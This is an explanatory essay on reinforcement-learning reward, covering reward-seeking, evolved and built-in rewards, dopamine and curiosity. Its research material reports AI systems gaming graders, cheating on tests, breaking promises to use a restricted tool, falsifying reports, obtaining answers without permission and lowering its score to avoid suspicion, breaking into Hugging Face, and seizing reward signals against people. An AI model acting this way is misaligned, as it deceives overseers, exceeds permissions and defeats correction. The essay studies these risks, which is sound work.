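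Suppose the box normally shows 0.5, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses one step's reward if the test fails. Without the test, the agent expects a total reward of 500. With the test, it gets about 1,000 if the camera hypothesis is correct and 499.5 if it is wrong. So the test is worth doing if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about one in a thousand. An agent that succeeds would have a reason to stop people from taking the paper away. Cohen and colleagues expect this to end in a conflict over resources, since an agent can always make its reward a little more secure.

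Their conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its world works.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of experiments.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
- The experiment is cheap.
- Taking control of the reward is possible in the world the agent acts in, and a sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to prevent it.

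Turner disagrees mainly with the second assumption. An agent that chooses actions by estimating their effect on future reward has a reason to hold up the paper, but one that runs routines strengthened by past reward may understand how the camera works and still see no reason to fool it. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that agents trained in practice become more like AIXI as they improve.

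### When reward is an input

The button machine could not pursue reward because its policy received no information about reward. Many systems do receive such information. An agent that plans with a world model may also have a model that predicts how much reward each possible action will earn. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Even a planner won't necessarily try to take control of its reward signal, because that depends on what its reward model has learned. AlphaZero, for example, plans to win, but its search considers only legal chess moves, none of which can change who counts as the winner. A household robot has no such limit. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training selects for reward-seeking, a reader imagines an AI system rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system might suggest enjoyable exercise, as its designers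 intended. It might force the user to exercise without end, which would raise the measurements without tampering with the scoring process. Or it might ignore the user's body and set its own reward to the maximum. Only the last case is wireheading, although most people would object to the second just as strongly.

Language models can also learn from reward by reading about it, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. A model's context, the text it has in front of it while it works, may include records of earlier attempts and their scores. Suppose a model has learned from many games in which exactly one of two buttons gives a reward. If it reads that pressing red just gave a reward of 0, it will press blue next, although its parameters have not changed. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to produce a network that can then learn in this way. Unlike the machine stuck at 0.62,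 this model responds at once if someone changes the recorded reward.

A model that responds to a record of rewards may only be using it as evidence about the task. A cook who reads reviews to find out which dishes people enjoy is not necessarily cooking to get good reviews. But a model can also pursue a higher score when doing so conflicts with the task. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of o3, before any safety training, for a random odd number. Stray text in the context suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4.

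They picked this transcript as an example, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. In their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before alignment training, reasoned at great length about what each environment was "really about", including what its makers would want it to think they wanted. These models evidently have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, unlike the cleaning robot in Turner's example.

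### Measuring reward-seeking

As long as a grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader behave the same way. Describing a conflict between the developers and the grader in the prompt may not tell the two models apart, because a capable model may recognise the test and side with the developers because it expects the real grader to reward that. Reading the model's reasoning isn't reliable either, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

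Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. In one experiment, the beliefs concerned list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and ordinary loops, which do the same job in more lines. The method works like this:

1. The researchers use a language model to write thousands of invented news articles, memos and training manuals. These describe a world where the grader rewards list comprehensions but the developer's leadership wants loops.
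2. They train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how AI systems respond, so the model can't simply imitate what it has read.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses list comprehensions.

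Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the difference between the two copies the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a habit, such as using list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other party, here the developer, prefers $\neg f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that consistently followed the developer would have a negative gap.

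The opposing party is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership supported the law, and started using them. If the documents describe only what the grader wants, a model might likewise assume that users want it.

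The researchers also express the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A habit that already appears 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the model responds to the grader. Log-odds make such changes comparable with changes near the middle of the scale.

They tested the method on three models they had trained to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to several versions of o3 from one training run, using list comprehensions and two other harmless coding habits. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. So o3 did not simply become more responsive to whichever authority its training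 documents mentioned.

The promise-breaking experiment used the same method. The model had promised its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without it. The grader gap was 16 points (about 0.7 in log-odds) for the early version of o3 and 78 points (about 4.2) for the late one. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty depended largely on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

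This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to what it believed about graders. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. All the o3 versions came from before safety training, so the figures don't measure how the released model behaved.

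The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training and abilities differ from o3's in many ways, and one failed replication can't show which difference matters.

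### Seeking reward and gaming it

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with four cases:

| | Games the reward | Does what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks about reward** | A model sees that it could write the expected test results into its program, decides that this would score higher, and does it | A model sees the same shortcut but expects the grader to catch it, so it writes a proper program |
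| **Does not think about reward** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points, with no concept of a grader | A model writes a proper program without considering its score |

The boat fits Turner's account well, since it has learned a rewarded routine and nothing else about reward. The model that avoids the shortcut because it expects to be caught is more worrying than it looks. It behaves perfectly under supervision, but has no reason to when it predicts that nobody is checking or that the grader is easy to fool. Training can't easily correct this, because a model that predicts the grader well always gets the highest score.

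Training a model to game rewards seems to make it seek them, although the two are different. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that this version's average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A preference for list comprehensions is unrelated to cheating on tests, so the model had apparently learned something broader than a set of ways to cheat. A similar experiment with another open model, Kimi K2.5, produced a much smaller increase in the gap. According to Redwood, that model had also learned the cheating less thoroughly.

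### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If each task has its own trick, an AI system can do well by learning all the tricks and never thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training would favour reward-seeking instead. The model divides attempts at a task into those where the system reasons about reward and those where it does not. The kind that earns more reward becomes more common, and the system gets better at the kind it practises more. What it learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

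Training on varied tasks can favor the general habit of asking "what does the grader check?" over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose there is enough computing power for 100 updates. With a single task, the habit and the trick for that task could each get up to 100 updates' worth of practice. With 100 different tasks, each trick gets practice from only one update. But if a tenth of what the system learns about graders carries over from every other task, the habit gets the equivalent of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 updates on each task, almost eleven times as much as the trick, without any change in the rewards.

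The effect appears in the simulations only if reasoning about reward improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The essay describes some of its other simplifications as unrealistic, such as treating the two kinds of skill as completely separate. One commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general abilities of every kind, perhaps including the ability to work out what a user wants.

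In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues developed a fuller theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several training set-ups and models. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If this is right, reward-seeking becomes a more serious problem as developers try to make models more general. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now uses roughly a million environments and more computing power than the initial training on text.

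Reward alone doesn't determine which goals a model learns, because it can only act on what the model already does. Using another simplified model, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows that the solution a learner reaches can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Two models could therefore receive the same rewards and end up with different goals. This might help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, although nobody has tested that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make reward-seeking less likely by changing the instructions during training so that a model with good aims also earns close to the highest reward.

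### Seizing the signal

A learner that pursues its reward may have less reason to become capable than its designers hoped. If Silver and colleagues' pebble collector can raise the pebble count directly, it can get its reward without collecting pebbles, so it doesn't need to understand tides and machines.

Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The value of its situation is 10. Once the agent's estimate reaches 10, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the agent learns nothing more from the reward, however little it knows about the rest of the world. A planner of the kind that Cohen and colleagues imagine might keep improving to protect its reward from interference, but its new skills would mostly serve that purpose.

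Current models already direct some of their effort at how they are scored instead of at the task. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of their attempts on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then made its own solution slightly worse, because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Meinke also describes an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

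These models were all still learning, and finding a hidden grader takes considerable skill, but a high score can stop being evidence of the ability it was meant to measure. How much a learner loses by this probably depends on whether it is easier for it to master the task or to get the reward without doing the task. Moving the reward inside the system can make the reward easier to get directly. In a small experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a language model chose its own training rewards, and in one of 60 runs it learned to announce that its answers deserved full marks. A chess program can't do this because no legal move changes the result of a lost game, but an agent with access to the computer that calculates its reward may be able to change the reward after failing the task.

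## Rewards built in by evolution or by an outer learning process

Evolution gave squirrels an inborn rule that makes food pleasant, and a squirrel can only learn what brings that pleasure. Engineers can copy this by letting an outer process, such as simulated evolution, choose the reward rule a machine learns from. The machine may then need no outside score during its life. But if the outer process chose the rule by some standard of success, the external objective may only have moved to an earlier stage.

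### Two searches, one inside the other

Singh and colleagues call the reward function that produces the most successful learners the optimal reward function. To find it, an outer search tries out reward functions, and each trial contains the whole lifetime of a learning agent:

1. The outer process picks a candidate reward function $r$.
2. A new agent starts life in a randomly chosen environment and learns to collect as much of this reward as it can.
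3. When the agent's life ends, the outer process scores everything that happened with a fitness function $F$, such as the number of meals eaten. The agent never sees this score.
4. The outer process repeats steps 2 and 3 over many lives and averages the scores. It then tries other reward functions and keeps the best one.

In symbols, the search is for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

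where $M$ is an environment, $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from $r$, and $h$ is the history of its life. $F$ is the external criterion and $r$ is a built-in reward. One of the candidates simply rewards fitness itself, for example with +1 for each meal, so the best reward can't do worse than that. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether it could do better.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contains food. After opening it, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps but the boxes stay empty for the first half of its life. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which gave different values to being hungry or full and to having the boxes open, half-open or closed.

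The best reward function rewarded eating. It also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when the agent had just opened a box, although opening an empty box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes during the first half of their lives, so when food appeared they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. They then ran back and forth and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't always stop to eat.

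### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

The difference can be much larger than this. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put an agent in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square, and kept no record of where it had already looked. The researchers searched for the best weights in this reward:

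$$r = \beta_E\, \phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The value in the brackets is 0.5 when $c$ is 2 and 0.99 when $c$ is 100. The best weights found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the agent hadn't done recently.

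| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Best reward found | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked, and plans accordingly | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a world model that wrongly predicted food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The better reward kept the agent moving systematically through the corridors, even though the model was still wrong.

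In another test, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From some squares, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. Rewarding anything besides eating didn't help agents that could plan that far, nor did it help agents that couldn't plan at all, because they moved at random whatever the reward was. For agents in between, a better reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

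Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward different from its designer's goal. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about people from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about descendants, but someone without that understanding can leave more by also valuing eating and sex. Since every real agent has limits, a good internal reward will usually differ from the external criterion, though the difference should matter less as learners improve.

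A good reward rule can also work in more than one world. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. Agents rewarded only for eating kept trying to get through the dark room or the wind. When the researchers added a penalty for being in places the agent predicted badly and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried, the agents took the long way round. With the same weights on the penalty and bonus in both worlds, the number of worms eaten per 10,000 steps rose from 138 to 896 in the dark-room world and from 335 to 801 in the windy one.

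### Simulated creatures with inherited evaluations

Researchers wrote the fitness function in all these experiments. An earlier simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) did without one. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Creatures die if they run out of energy or if a predator kills them, and can reproduce once they have stored enough energy. Each creature has two small neural networks. One, the evaluation network, rates how good its current situation is, and stays the same for life. The other, the action network, chooses its moves and changes as it learns. The creature's reward is the change in its evaluation from one step to the next:

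$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is what the creature senses at step $t$. If a creature's evaluation network rates being next to food at 0.7 and being far from it at 0.4, approaching food earns a reward of 0.3 and leaving it costs 0.3. Offspring inherit the evaluation network and the starting version of the action network, with random changes. If an evaluation network leads creatures to learn useful habits, they have more offspring and the network becomes more common.

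Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. In the populations that did both, creatures' inherited evaluations of food at first varied less than their inherited behaviour, but later varied more. Ackley and Littman argued that creatures initially needed an evaluation that rewarded approaching food because they had to learn to do it, but that the evaluation mattered less once the behaviour had become innate. This is a form of the Baldwin effect, in which abilities that animals once had to learn gradually become innate because learning them keeps animals alive until helpful mutations arise.

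Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests or code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. They stopped each trial after 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive.

| Creatures | Average survival of the population, in steps |
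|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 |
| Only learn | 1,015 |
| Keep fixed random networks | 905 |
| Wander at random | 864 |
| Only evolve | 837 |

Learning and evolution ranked in the same order as in the original simulation, but adding evolution to learning increased survival by only 6%. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules helped much more, raising survival from 1,075 steps to 1,277. The trials were probably too short for evolution to have much effect, since Ackley and Littman reported some of their effects from runs of over three million steps. It is also unclear why learning helped creatures whose evaluation networks had never been improved by selection. The rebuilt simulation is therefore stronger evidence for the value of learning during life than for the value of inheriting good evaluations.

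Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give a more general reason to think that learners need some evaluation they haven't learned. An animal can improve by learning only if something in it judges which changes are improvements. If the animal learned how to make that judgement, another judgement must have guided that learning, and so on, so at least one evaluator must be innate. Their simulated agents lived in tiny worlds with 16 states and four actions. Unlike Ackley and Littman's creatures, which could sense their own health and energy, these agents had no direct clues to their fitness. In some worlds, they still evolved fairly accurate evaluators. The evaluators also misrepresented the world in systematic ways that often improved behaviour.

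### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Testing reward functions one by one becomes impractical when they are complicated. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead used a neural network as the reward function and trained it in small steps. They call its rewards intrinsic, although they are built-in rewards in the sense that each new agent starts life with a finished rule. The update for the reward network's parameters η follows the slope

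$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}}_t\; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; \nabla_\eta \theta_t\right]$$

where $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the task score that the agent collects during the rest of its life. The last factor measures how a small change in the reward network would have changed the agent's own parameters θ through learning. The other two factors form the ordinary policy gradient, with the task score as the return. Every agent starts with a random policy, so only the reward function can carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

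In one experiment, an agent could visit three objects whose task rewards stayed fixed during its life but differed between lives. A gave between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged visits to B, encouraged the agent to try A and C, and then favoured whichever had given more task reward. In a harder version, the agent had to find a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned directly from the task reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward did almost as well as possible. In a third version, the task rewards of A and C swapped every 250 attempts, and shortly before each swap the learned reward began to penalise visits to the object the agent currently preferred. When the agent had to find a hidden goal, the learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found it, a kind of curiosity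 that nobody had designed.

The learned reward also worked for agents with reversed controls, extra diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. One method that instead passed on a ready-made policy worked better as long as nothing changed, because its agents already knew how to move around, but it did badly when the controls were reversed. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to do rather than how to do it, as a policy does.

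These agents still depended on a score from outside. The reward network took the agent's whole history as input, including the task's external rewards, and nothing else in that history showed whether A or C was better. The agent learned only from internal rewards, but the network computed them using the external ones. The task's designer set the external reward for each object in these experiments, although one could regard those rewards as sensations, like the taste of a fruit.

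An outer process can also learn the learning algorithm. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each experience. A large population of agents shared this network while each learned in its own environment, and the outer process adjusted the network to improve their performance. A version trained on 57 Atari games also worked in very different games it had not been trained on. On several benchmarks, the discovered algorithm beat or matched the best human-designed algorithms, and it improved when the training environments were more varied. The agents also learned to make useful predictions that nobody had specified, such as when large rewards were coming. The outer process replaced the hand-written update rule, but each agent still received an external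 reward from its game.

### Built-in reward in the brain

People are the strongest evidence that a general intelligence can learn from built-in reward. Much of what we know about this learning concerns dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to send signals. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists recorded dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their activity dropped at the moment it was due.

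The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, nothing predicts the light, and there is no discounting. When the light comes on, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Neuroscientists have found this pattern in many experiments, so it is well established that some dopamine activity resembles a prediction error. They disagree about how much of dopamine's role this explains. Dopamine activity also varies with movement and novelty, and on one view dopamine mainly makes an animal want things whose value it has already learned. Calculating a prediction error requires a reward to compare with the prediction, so something in the brain has to determine which events count as rewarding.

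Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. They treat the body's state $H_t$ as a set of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has an ideal level or set point, $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from these set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome $K_t$, such as a meal, reduces it:

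$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how quickly the drive grows with distance. Suppose only one quantity matters and $n$ is twice $m$, so the drive is the square of the distance. A meal that adds 4 units has a value of 100 − 36 = 64 for an animal 10 units below its set point, and 16 − 0 = 16 for one 4 units below. For an animal already at its set point, its value is 0 − 16 = −16.

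Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. If we add up discounted rewards over an animal's life, most of the drive terms combine and leave

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The animal can't change its starting state $H_0$, so it gets the most reward by keeping its future drives as small as possible. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both taste and the animal's need for sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to explain how the brain could adjust learned values when the body's needs change.

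The proof covers only the formula and doesn't show that it describes animals. The theory resembles an older one by the psychologist Clark Hull, who traced all motivation to bodily needs. Singh and colleagues review evidence that bodily needs don't explain all motivation. For example, monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Reducing bodily needs is therefore probably only part of the reward that evolution built in.

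Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a broader theory that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and starts life without knowledge of the world. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its mostly innate circuits supply the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's theory a remarkable synthesis and describes the related idea that evolution may have given different parts of the cortex their own training signals.

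Researchers don't seriously doubt that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, thirst and pain. The claims that the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing and that every desire comes from innate rewards are much more controversial. Innate circuits can detect sugar on the tongue, but they can't contain a built-in detector for an unfair tax, so some learned process has to connect those circuits to the idea of an unfair tax. Byrnes describes the brain's overall learning algorithm as one that nobody has invented yet.

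### Does natural selection count as an external objective?

If the general picture is right, there is a simple argument from people to machines:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. During their lives, they learn from rewards that their own brains compute, by rules that evolution built in.
3. A system can therefore become generally intelligent without receiving an external reward signal during its life.

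People learn from praise, marks and wages, but these are events in the world, not reward signals. Praise affects a child because the child's brain makes approval rewarding, and a teacher cannot set that reward directly. This does not show that built-in reward would be enough on its own. Genes also provide a brain that learns quickly, and children learn a great deal by prediction and imitation. A randomly wired network with a human reward function might learn very little.

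A more serious objection is that natural selection did provide an external criterion, the number of descendants our ancestors left, and that our built-in rewards are the result. In the terms of the optimal reward problem, evolution is the outer search, which selects the rewards, and a person's lifetime of learning is the inner search. A critic can therefore accept that a child needs no external reward and still argue that producing the child required an external criterion.

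One reply is that selection caused our traits but is not a goal we pursue. A baby that formed by pure chance, identical in every atom to an ordinary one, would have no history of selection but would learn as other children do. The history therefore makes no difference to how the reward works once it exists. This seems right, but such a baby will never appear, so the critic can answer that we still need a realistic way to find a good reward function and a brain that can learn from it. Selection is the only process known to have found both for a general intelligence.

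Another reply, which the experiments support well, is that fitness doesn't specify what people pursue. In the corridors, the criterion was worms, but the best reward mostly favoured doing something new. An agent that planned more deeply would have had a different best reward under the same criterion. So even with a complete description of natural selection, we couldn't work out what a person wants unless we also knew the person's abilities and surroundings. But an external criterion can shape a reward without specifying anyone's goals, so this reply doesn't show that we could have done without one.

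An outer process evidently doesn't need a stated objective, but it does need some regular difference between what survives and what doesn't. Mitchell and Forrest note that Ackley and Littman wrote no fitness function, and that fitness emerged from what the creatures did. Nature has no written fitness function either, so one could deny that selection is an objective at all. Still, Ackley and Littman chose how their world worked, and those choices affected which creatures reproduced. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, a creature needs 60 units of energy to reproduce and uses 0.3 on each move, so creatures that waste energy leave fewer offspring.

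The objection therefore refutes the claim that human intelligence arose without an external criterion, but not the claim that an intelligent system can learn without an external reward signal and pursue goals that nobody assigned. It is less certain how much an outer process must do in future. If Silver and colleagues are right that almost any reward is enough for a powerful learner, choosing the reward carefully may matter little, but something still has to produce the learner. Evolution did so at least once, though that doesn't rule out other ways.

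### Norms that come from the agent's own organisation

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would say this debate overlooks what makes a standard an agent's own. Enactivism is the view that living beings perceive and think by acting in their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain that living things continually produce and maintain themselves, so events can go well or badly for them. Food matters to a squirrel because it will die without food, whether or not anyone evaluates how it is doing. Norms, or standards of success and failure, arise from this need.

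Rafiee and Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, distinguish between whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. An image classifier that learns from human labels can't evaluate itself and has no standards of its own. A thermostat can measure how far the room is from the target temperature, but someone else sets the target. Reinforcement learning agents can judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but their reward function comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton think that rewards for curiosity or learning progress are a step towards autonomy, but that no artificial system has fully achieved it.

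By this standard, moving a reward calculation inside a machine doesn't make the reward the machine's own. A robot could use Keramati and Gutkin's formula with its battery level as the bodily state, but an engineer would choose the set point, and could make it half charge as easily as full. An enactivist can say the squirrel is different because its existence depends on staying near its set points. But the squirrel didn't choose them either, and animals don't always act to maintain themselves. Pacific salmon swim upstream to breed and then die. Selection explains this easily, but it is hard to derive from the salmon's need to preserve its own organisation.

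The enactive view may well be right about what it takes for something to matter to a system. It is less clear that a system needs norms of its own to do well across a wide range of tasks, and Rafiee and Sutton offer no experiment on this. They ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its learned skills in working order. Until someone settles this, nobody can build two otherwise similar agents, one with such norms and one without, and compare what they learn.

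## Rewards for curiosity, novelty and control

Infants investigate objects that seem to break the laws of physics, and preschool children prefer toys whose workings are unclear. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings as signs that people explore partly to learn how the world works. Engineers have tried to produce similar behaviour in machines by using intrinsic rewards, which depend on an agent's own learning, experience or control. Because these rewards aren't defined by a task, the same rule can be used in a video game or a simulated robot. If intrinsic rewards were enough for general intelligence, an engineer could put a learner in a rich world without deciding what it should achieve there.

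### Prediction error

The simplest rule rewards an agent for surprise. The agent's world model forecasts what it will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the mistake:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is an observation such as a screen image, $a_t$ is the action and $f$ is the forecast. The function φ turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Suppose a switch always opens a door, and the feature is 1 when the door is open. If the model first forecasts 0.2, pressing the switch earns a reward of 0.64. After some practice it forecasts 0.9, and the reward falls to 0.01. The agent will then earn more by trying something it can't yet predict.

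The choice of features to predict matters a lot. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it worked better. This training does little to make the network represent things the agent can't affect, such as passing clouds. A network with fixed random weights also produced surprisingly good features.

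### The noisy television

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. Let a coin toss count as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the coin is fair and the model forecasts $q$, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The best forecast for the coin is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25. Once an agent rewarded for prediction error has learned to predict the door and everything else predictable nearby, it gets the most reward by watching the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen of random static would hold the agent's attention in the same way.

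Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a general version. They measure surprise by how improbable an observation was, and split its average into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)\right] = I(s_t; \theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t, \theta)$$

The history so far is $h_t$, and θ is the unknown facts about how the world works. The first part is the information that the observation $s_t$ carries about those facts. The second is noise, which would remain even if the agent knew θ. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The next toss has an average surprise of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are information about the coin and 0.5 are noise. Once a tail has come up, the agent knows that the coin is fair. It learns nothing from later tosses, but each has a surprise of one bit, so the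 agent receives more reward after it has finished learning than before.

Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching a goal in the farthest room never found it, while those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

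The same trap can appear by accident. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a series of rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's actions so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Near the edge of a room, the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, so an agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

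### Rewarding what the agent learns

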